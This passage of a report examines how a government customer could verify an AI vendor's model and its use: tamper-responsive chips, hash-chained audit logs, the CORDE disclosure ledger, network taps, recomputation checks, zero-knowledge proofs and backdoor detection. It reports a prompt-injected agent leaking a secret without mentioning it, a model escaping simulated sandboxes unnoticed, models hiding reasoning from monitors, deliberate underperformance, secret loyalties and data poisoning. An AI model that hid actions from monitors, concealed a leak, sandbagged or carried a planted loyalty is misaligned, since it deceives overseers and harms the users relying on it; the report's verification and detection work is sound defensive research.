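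If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. Its owners could also choose to have it destroy the chip. Either response would answer the objection about seals, because the weights would become unreadable before anyone could copy them. The ministry might worry about a false alarm, or about a vendor deliberately triggering the response. The proposal keeps the tamper detector separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the response remotely, which protects against sabotage better than against a technician's mistake.

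One suggested use is almost the same as the ministry's case. A leading developer's model would run on devices that another state controls. That state would have private and irrevocable access, so the developer would never learn what it asks the model. The developer would know that nobody could alter the model, copy it or remove its safeguards.

The design could also undo this promise by requiring new firmware every three months or so to keep security current, with the guarantee processor blocking the chip if no update came. For a ministry, that would be worse than an expiring key, because it would stop every model on the chip, including other vendors' models. The interval is adjustable, and the power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states voting together. A sovereign customer would want both settled before it bought the hardware, along with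 a rule that no later update could revoke its access.

Nobody can buy such a device yet. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security, which would be a particular problem here because the enclosure has to withstand a state from the first day. Ansari discusses this design under on-chip metering and rates that mechanism as needing research and development, meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Nobody knows how much passing all the chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down, and if the guarantee processor fails or somebody breaks it, the whole scheme fails.

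Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would then take another four years to become common enough for governments to rely on worldwide. A ministry and its vendor would need only enough for a few server rooms, so they could skip most of those last four years. They would still have to persuade a chip maker to build it for them.

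## Audit logs and checking them by recomputation

The vendor needs a record of use to learn what the ministry's staff ask the model to do, but the ministry keeps that record. Hashes can reveal later edits, and rerunning a sample of the recorded requests can expose entries that were false from the start. Neither method can detect a request that was never recorded.

### What an entry has to hold

Suppose an analyst asks version 1 of the model to summarise the movements of a list of phones. A useful log entry contains the full request, the output, the model version and its standing instructions, the analyst's identity and the time. Many models now work as agents, taking several steps and calling other programs, or tools, along the way. For an agent, the entry also needs to include each tool called, what the model sent to it and what came back. Tool calls often reveal more about purpose than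 the prompt does. A request to summarise movements could serve almost any purpose, but a query to the national register of citizens narrows the possibilities.

If someone is going to rerun the request later, the entry also needs technical details such as the seed, the starting number from which the computer generates randomness. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so without the seed an honest rerun would probably give a different answer. A risk score alone for each prompt, like the ones Claude Gov's monitor records, would not help with a rerun.

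### Chained hashes and commitments

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Deleting an entry breaks the chain in the same way. Checking the log against the latest hash therefore reveals changes to any earlier entry.

The ministry could still rewrite entry 500 and quickly recalculate every later hash. The new chain would look valid. An outsider could detect the change only if they already held a hash from the old chain, so the ministry has to hand one over regularly. This hash is called a commitment because it fixes the record's content without revealing it.

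A courier can carry a commitment out of an isolated network on paper, because with a common type of hash it is only 64 characters long, however many entries it covers. A security officer can read every character before it leaves, and the vendor learns neither the content nor the number of the requests.

Many logs arrange their hashes in a tree instead of a chain. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of ten million, the ministry needs to reveal only that entry and about 24 hashes. If a neighbouring entry is short and predictable, someone could guess its contents and test the guess against its hash, so careful systems add a random number to each entry before hashing it.

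A commitment made on March 3 shows that nobody has changed that day's record since March 3. The ministry could still have left out or made up entries before it committed the record that evening. Committing every hour would leave less time for this, but somebody would have to carry 24 hashes a day out of the building.

The ministry could also keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show different ones to different readers. Readers can detect this "split view" by comparing the hashes they hold, if they know about each other.

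### CORDE, a ledger of what leaves

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a working system that prevents split views without relying on readers to compare what they were shown. CORDE protects users of a model that someone else runs. A TEE hides their prompts from the provider, but the provider may still need some information for safety monitoring, and an agent has to send queries to outside services. Under CORDE's "confine or declare" rule, anything derived from a user's prompts stays inside the TEE unless the system first records exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why.

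The procedure has five steps:

1. The model runs in one TEE and the ledger, the log of declarations, runs in another.
2. When data has to leave, the program running the model sends a declaration to the ledger.
3. The ledger stores the declaration, gives it the next number in that user's sequence and confirms.
4. Only then does the program release the data, which must match the declaration.
5. The user later asks for the records and includes a fresh random number. The ledger signs a reply that states the latest number in the sequence, so the user can check that none is missing.

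Attestation covers the software in both TEEs. Before sending a prompt, the user checks that the approved program is running and checks which ledger it reports to. Each ledger creates its own signing key inside its TEE, so the provider cannot send declarations to one ledger and show the user another. Ordinary attestation would not detect this substitution, because both ledgers would be running approved software.

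In one demonstration, the researchers gave an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hostile instructions, and the agent sent the secret to an outside address. Its answer gave the opening hours but didn't mention the leak. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the secret in the declaration.

To measure how much declarations slow agents down, Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They used an open model with 32 billion weights on an NVIDIA H100. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44%. Both systems ran in a TEE, so this difference excludes any slowdown from confidential computing. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and a ledger spread over three machines could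 handle about 880 a second. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched their declarations.

CORDE would suit a ministry whose model runs in the vendor's cloud. The vendor could receive safety alerts, and the ministry could read each one exactly as the vendor received it. However, the vendor could declare a message that only it can decode. Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the odd message would stay on record. They also note that even tightly limited alerts, like those in OpenAI's safety service, may reveal more as they accumulate.

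CORDE is much less useful to the vendor because it records disclosures, not uses. A forbidden search whose results stay inside the TEE produces no declaration. A similar ledger could presumably record every request. The US Defense Department counted tens of millions of prompts in five months, which averages only a few per second, far below what the prototype handled. But CORDE assumes that the TEEs are secure, and the prototype ran on AMD's SEV-SNP, which the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks both defeated. The records also become permanently unavailable if enough of the ledger's machines fail at once, and a reader can't tell whether the failure was an accident or sabotage.

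### Recording traffic at the cable

In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, who works at MIRI, proposes recording what enters and leaves the servers without relying on the servers' software or on any chip that both sides would have to trust. Cankaya wrote it with a treaty between rival states in mind. The design uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, which stock exchanges and telephone companies already use.

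1. The AI servers sit inside a guarded perimeter, and every cable that crosses it has a tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices. It can't distinguish a prompt from a routine file transfer.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that a piece of fused glass splits in two, so the owner and the inspector receive the same signal. The owner recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
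4. The owner keeps the traffic and writes an index of which slices belong to which request.
5. The inspector later picks slices at random, and the owner brings the traffic behind them into a sealed room on its own premises.
6. At least three computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the requests and screen them against the agreed rules. The owner trusts one computer, the inspector another and a third party the last. A verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

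The owner can't prepare for the audit by altering the entries selected for inspection, because the inspector chooses them after the hashes have left. The tap can be very simple, which leaves little in it to attack. The complicated work happens in the sealed room, on a small share of the traffic.

Even the fast processor that reruns the model can be an ordinary commercial one. A small trusted device gives it the request but withholds the recorded output, so a processor rigged to fake a match wouldn't have the answer it needed to return.

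If the owner can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the audit. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret, because the owner may have used another model, someone may have recorded the wrong software version, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya warns that the owner will be tempted to cheat if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that an inspector who treats every mismatch as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. The two sides therefore need to decide beforehand how they will investigate mismatches.

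A ministry would object that the number of hashes roughly follows the amount of traffic, which may itself be secret. Carrying the hashes out once a day would hide which hours were busy, but probably not which days. Cankaya also wants continuous monitoring of the cabling, of everyone who enters and of any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. States might accept that in a treaty about dangerous AI, but few defence ministries would accept it as a condition of buying software.

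The design also has a weakness in that the owner might send information past the taps, for example by radio or through the power supply. This matters more for a usage policy than for a treaty on large-scale AI development. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leakage below kilobits per second than to eliminate it. That may be low enough to make large hidden projects impractical, but even 100 bits per second would carry a 1,000-character answer in 80 seconds, so somebody could still ask the model a few forbidden questions.

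Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya lists many open problems, including how to power the taps securely and where to put the inspector's end of the link.

### Telling rounding errors from a changed model

Rerunning a computation honestly can give a different answer because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A GPU adds up a huge number of values, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large open model with random choice switched off and got 80 different outputs.

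Their own method separates this harmless variation from a real change. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The usual sampling procedure adds a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The verifier runs the agreed model with the same seed, which gives the same random numbers, and finds the token it would have picked. It then calculates how far the recorded token falls short:

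δ = z(verifier's token) − z(recorded token)

If the tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding errors change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, so they produce few gaps, most of them small. A different model produces larger or more frequent gaps. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with the range it has measured in honest runs. It can process the prompt and the recorded output in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text token by token.

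Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, two with about 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected compression of the weights to 4 bits, which a provider might do to save money, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

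The method did worse when the honest runs came from several types of GPU. For the largest model, it could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0. Using the same hardware and software on both sides solved the problem, so a ministry and a vendor would benefit from agreeing on the hardware as well as the model.

None of the nine configurations tested on each model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning that removes refusals would probably shift the scores on ordinary requests enough to be detected eventually, but the experiments didn't test this. If the ministry's copy differs from the agreed model only when a rare trigger appears, every log entry without the trigger could pass the check.

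Any tolerance also gives a dishonest operator room to hide information in the permitted differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that a tolerance is often unnecessary, because two widely used programs for running models give repeatable results if the verifier knows the exact setup. The log has to include the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya also wrote software that imitated several NVIDIA GPUs and reproduced their results bit for bit without using them. The software is a proof of concept, not yet optimised for speed.

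Some hardware and software make logs much easier to check by recomputation. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. At standard precision, the numbers changed by about one part in ten million when the batch size changed. In one compressed format, they changed by up to 0.03, depending on which other requests were in the batch. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) found that a small AI chip gave identical results in every repetition and at every batch size. The models tested are far smaller than the ones ministries buy, but the results suggest asking about repeatability before choosing the hardware.

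Recomputation can also help the ministry when the vendor runs the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the provider sends the customer hashes of the model's intermediate results as it runs. The customer later picks a few stages of the calculation, and a TEE at the provider's site reruns only those. The customer never receives the weights, and the TEE doesn't need to hold the whole model. The same checks cover fine-tuning, so a ministry could verify that the vendor trained the ministry's custom version on the agreed data. The weakness is again that whoever owns the hardware may be able to break into the TEE.

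### How many entries to check

If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, a single check has a 1 − *f* chance of picking a true entry, and the chance that all *k* checks do so is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks find at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

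| Entries checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the log, so a sample of 300 works as well for ten million entries as for 40,000, and auditing even a large log needs little recomputation. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 false entries. If the ministry had falsified only 1,000 of the ten million, 300 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one. Weekly audits of that size would raise the chance to about 79% over a year, if the falsification continued at the same rate. Random checks can therefore catch routine cheating but will probably miss a single forbidden operation.

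The formula also assumes that each check of a false entry detects it. If reruns detect only half of the false entries checked, the 95% falls to about 78%.

### Proofs without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. It is a piece of data that lets a checker confirm a calculation was done correctly without seeing its secret inputs. The vendor would first publish a commitment to the weights. Whoever runs the model could then prove that the model matching that commitment produced a given output from a given request. A ministry could check the proof without having the weights, and a proof could also keep the request secret from the vendor. Neither side would have to trust a chip maker or the other side's computers.

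Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports timings for a proof program called DeepProve on the GPT-2 models from 2019, which are tiny by current standards. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for zkLLM, a proof program designed for language models, and Cankaya's system overview gives zkLLM's speed on a larger model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is about proofs of training but also includes timings for proofs of running a model.

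| Proof program | Model | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion weights | 104 seconds, for 16 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion weights | 526 seconds, for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds, for 2,048 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, for 512 tokens |

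The programs ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof is much faster than generating one, and takes 2.36 seconds for zkLLM with the 7-billion-weight model.

Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical for everyday services. They cite a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, with a separate proof for each token. Cankaya is more hopeful about zkLLM because one proof can cover a whole request and the inspector needs only a sample, which is the relevant way to count for an audit. At 803 seconds per proof, a GPU can produce about 107 a day, so three GPUs would be enough for 300 daily checks.

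zkLLM tested models only up to 13 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the method works for much larger ones. In those tests, proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that continued, a model 100 times as large as the largest tested would need more than two hours per proof, and 300 proofs a day would keep about 28 GPUs busy, which a defence ministry could afford.

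The proofs also use whole numbers, while GPUs use rounded decimals, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the one the analyst received. Reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem.

Other researchers are trying to make these proofs faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes milliseconds, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. The method is this fast because each proof reveals some of the model's internal values and weights, which a vendor might not accept.

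Lagrange, the company that makes DeepProve, and the US defence contractor Raytheon have promoted zero-knowledge proofs for military AI. The GPT-2 timings are a safer guide to what DeepProve can do than these vendor claims.

### Requests outside the log

Recomputation doesn't reveal a second copy of the weights on an unlisted server, because the listed server's log entries can all be accurate and every rerun can still match them.

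The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared uses as a separate task from checking the declared ones. It draws on published work and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of checks that states could combine.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
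| Network taps | Traffic to compare with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computing to compare with the declared total | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
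| National intelligence | Evidence a state gathers for itself | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. They expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research advances considerably, while the three layers that rely on people could start sooner.

A vendor could use fewer of these layers than a state could. The paper concerns projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a power meter that would expose a hidden data centre could easily miss one extra server. The vendor also has no intelligence agency. The ministry's staff might break the law by telling a company about classified work, so a whistleblower programme would need the government's consent and someone legally allowed to hear the complaint.

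### True entries that don't settle the question

Rerunning a logged request shows whether the entry is accurate, but not whether the contract allowed the request. For example, if a request concerns a set of phones, the agreed model will give the same answer whoever owned them. Someone who has a security clearance and whom the vendor trusts therefore still has to read the entry to judge whether the request was allowed.

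Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors do some of the reading inside the sealed room and release only a brief verdict. That would protect the ministry's secrets fairly well. But an AI inspector would know nothing about the phones beyond what is in the entry, and someone could write text in the log to mislead it.

A log could include the model's visible reasoning, the notes it writes while working out an answer, which might give a better idea of what a task was for. But these notes are becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are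 weakening faster than the institute expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only manage problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their notes when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute that ran the tests tried this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use.

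Records of a model's actions can also fail to reveal misbehaviour. In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

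## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

Hashes and attestation can show a ministry that it is running the model it accepted, but not whether somebody trained hidden behaviour into that model before delivery. To look for such behaviour, the ministry can test what the model does, examine its weights or ask for evidence of how the vendor made it. Researchers have found most of the backdoors they planted in some small models, but no published method can show that a model has nothing hidden in it.

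### Backdoors, secret loyalties and open refusals

A backdoor ties hidden behaviour to a trigger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a think-tank commentary, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code if told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws if told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. A customer who tested such a model only with 2023 dates would have missed the security flaws.

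*A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls a model secretly loyal if someone intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a state, a company or an executive at the vendor. Some secret loyalties are narrow, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action, much like backdoors. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its favoured actor in every task and choose how to do so. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that testers then have no fixed trigger to search for.

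The word "intentionally" limits this definition to loyalties that someone meant to create. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and resulted from the model's information about its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though any government using the model would have wanted to know about it. Tests could have revealed the behaviour but not whether anyone intended it.

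Open refusals are not hidden behaviour. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, which a developer documents in its published rules for the model. If a model openly declines to help design a biological weapon, the ministry can read about the restriction, confirm it with a few prompts and decide whether to buy. The behaviour would be hidden if the model appeared to cooperate but deliberately did poor work, as the US government feared in its "poisoned update" argument against Anthropic. Testers therefore need a list from the vendor of what it has trained the model to decline, and any restriction missing from that list counts as a finding.

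### From delivery to freeze

A ministry could start from the way the US Defense Department tests new versions of Claude. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, add advice on approval and record-keeping. Combining the two, a ministry might test version 2 like this:

1. Baseline: the ministry runs version 1 on a fixed set of prompts and records how well it does.
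2. Mission-like prompts: staff add prompts that imitate current work, especially tasks that somebody might want the model to do badly. They keep these from the vendor.
3. Comparison: testers run both versions on the same prompts and examine the cases in which version 2 refuses, does worse or behaves differently.
4. Approval: more than one person signs off, and a log records who they were, what they tested and how the model should behave.
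5. Freeze: the ministry adds version 2 to its register of approved versions. Any later change sends the model back for testing.

The comparison can require many test tasks. Suppose version 1 does 90% of surveillance-related tasks correctly, and someone has secretly reduced this to 85% in version 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, by the usual statistical standard, testers need about 680 such tasks for each version. If the drop is only to 89%, they need nearly 15,000. They also have to score these tasks separately from the rest of the test. If 60 of 3,000 test prompts concern surveillance, a fall from 90% to 85% changes only three answers, too few to notice in the overall score.

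The freeze has to cover small changes too. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty. After one small training step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, leaked information they were supposed to have unlearned, and gave dishonest answers. Ordinary models may well be more stable. Still, if an integrator fine-tunes an accepted model even slightly, the ministry can't assume that the old test results apply.

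### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose version 2 passes 3,000 tests without a single failure. If it failed on a fraction *p* of inputs of that kind, its chance of passing all *n* tests would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

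| Clean tests | Failure rate is below | Failures this still allows in ten million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise every failure, that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. If staff wrote 50 questions and reworded each 60 times, the resulting 3,000 prompts might provide only as much evidence as 50, which gives a limit of about 6%. The model may also behave differently under test. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that models can sometimes detect evaluations. Prompts taken from the ministry's past work are presumably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

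Even perfect tests of this kind provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a rare trigger. If a trigger appears in one real prompt in a million, the chance that 3,000 typical prompts include it is about 0.3%, so the model will almost certainly pass. In ten million real prompts, the trigger would appear about ten times. The ministry's claim of a failure rate below 0.1% would still be true. But whoever planted the backdoor chose when it would activate, so those ten prompts could be the ones where failure does the most harm.

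### Tests that see only the outputs

The easiest tests for a vendor to permit are black-box tests, which use only prompts and answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent can run such tests. They trained 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked.

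The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool that used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings improved success on some models and reduced it on others, partly because the agent followed false leads in their noisy results.

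A ministry would have a harder task, because every model in the experiment had a planted behaviour and the agent never had to decide whether there was anything to find. Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and a ministry wouldn't know which group its own model resembled. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

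*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests whether backdoors can be found by feeding a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. The study used twenty ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a coffee recipe, on six open models with 3 to 15 billion weights. The method found backdoors in five of the six, and 92.0% of its alarms were correct. A single starting prompt led to a detection only 19.2% of the time, so the result depended on trying many. Repeating the same prompt instead of feeding back the answer worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

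*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that narrow secret loyalties can escape audits limited to a model's outputs. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an exercise in which human auditors with access to the weights and training data uncovered a planted goal, while a team that could only question the model did not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise with human auditors, in which outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box tests alone are insufficient for national security.

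### Comparing the new model with the old

If the ministry already trusts a model and receives a fine-tuned version of it, testers can look at what the fine-tuning changed. Bulut (2026) studied almost exactly this case in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, though with a tiny model of 270 million weights. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to a different address from the one in the task.

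The review had three steps:

1. A script compared the weights of the trusted model and the update. Without running any text through either, it listed on one page the words that the change affected most.
2. GPT-6 Astra read the page, together with six example tasks and a short brief that stated what the update was supposed to change.
3. It estimated the probability that the update did anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover. Above 50%, the update counted as flagged.

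The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, describing the change correctly in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean updates. When the brief allowed the change of address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. The files were the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on what the supplier had disclosed, as it should.

A flag would still need investigation. If one update in a hundred contained such a backdoor, these error rates imply that only about 28% of flagged updates would be backdoored. In 12 attempts, the method never found a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. It also found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model. In a brief trial on a model with 1 billion weights, it flagged all 9 backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew it.

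A less demanding check, which compared the probabilities both models gave to each next word on the six ordinary tasks, did at least as well. With this information, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. The secret phrase never appeared in the tasks, but the backdoor made the wrong address slightly more likely even without it. An ordinary test would miss this because the model would still have written the right address. A vendor could in principle supply these probabilities without handing over any weights, which makes this the most promising result for a customer with limited access.

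*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several such methods on a model with 4 billion weights. Each method produced a ranked list of words that might point to hidden behaviour. The best one, which compares weights, put a telling word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a ministry would have to spot it among unrelated ones. No method withstood every attempt at evasion.

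Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent signs of a backdoor also appeared in the controls. Comparing an updated model with the previous version shows what the model learned, and much of that will be harmless.

### Scanning a model without a trusted predecessor

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights and reported few false alarms, but says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder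 case, in which researchers planted a backdoor that responded to a topic. Only one of the 512 text samples they drew from the model was related to the backdoor.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe a detector trained on examples labelled as clean or backdoored. They report 100% accuracy on adapters for three families of small models, using only the adapters' weights, which looks much better than Bulut's zero out of 48. A ministry could not train a detector this way on its vendor's backdoors, because it has no collection of them.

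These methods need different amounts of access, and no one has published a test of any of them on a model as large as the ones governments are now buying.

| Method | Access the testers need | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by an AI agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | 70 billion weights |
| Feeding answers back (Hasan and Hossain) | Prompts and answers | 15 billion |
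| Comparing word probabilities (Bulut) | Word probabilities from the old and new models | 0.27 billion |
| Summary of the weight change (Bulut) | Weights of both models | 1 billion |
| Ranked word lists (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of both models for the best method | 4 billion |
| Trigger scanner (Microsoft) | The new model's files | 14 billion |
| Trained detector (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter weights and labelled examples | About 3 billion |

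A ministry that holds unencrypted weights can use most of these methods if its contract allows. If the vendor encrypts the weights or runs the model in its own cloud, the ministry can only send prompts and read the answers unless the vendor agrees to provide more access.

Comparisons also rely on version 2 being a fine-tuned copy of a model the ministry trusts. This may not be true of Claude, since Anthropic trains a new model for each update. If the vendor trained version 2 from scratch, nearly all its weights would differ from version 1's, and a comparison would not isolate anything suspicious. The vendor could supply an earlier stage of version 2 for comparison, but the ministry would have no more reason to trust that stage than the finished model, and anything planted before that stage would be in both.

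### Who might plant something

Tests can miss hidden behaviour, so it helps to know what kinds of attack might cause it. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They think sabotage is relatively easy to notice because test scores fall, but the surveillance tasks example suggests that a small, targeted drop would be much harder to catch.

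They describe three kinds of subversion. Political bias is the easiest to find because it appears whenever someone asks about the relevant subject. Backdoors are harder to find and already feasible. Sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations, worry them most in the long run. They judged that current models lacked this ability but might soon acquire it. Models are improving quickly, so a ministry shouldn't rely on that judgement for long.

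| Possible attacker | Likely way in | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| States | Hacking, recruited employees, suppliers | Most likely to attack |
| Vendor insiders, including executives | Their normal access | Moderately likely |
| AI agents with goals of their own | Work on training the next model | Not yet capable, but may be soon |
| Terrorist groups | Public data used for training | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

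Including executives matters most to a customer who distrusts the vendor. Senior managers can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne also note that engineers who work directly on training have the access they need and attract less attention.

Their account takes the US government's point of view and is mostly concerned with foreign adversaries. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the US executive branch could also be the favoured actor. The executive branch buys from the AI companies, regulates them and runs the agencies that test their models, so it has influence over the vendors and little incentive to look for a bias in its own favour.

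### Evidence of how the vendor made the model

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to plant hidden behaviour. Outsiders can put text on public websites and hope that a vendor collects it, while insiders can reach the private datasets that vendors use later in training. In one experiment they cite, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Training sets can contain trillions of tokens, too many for people to read, and even a very accurate filter may miss enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor.

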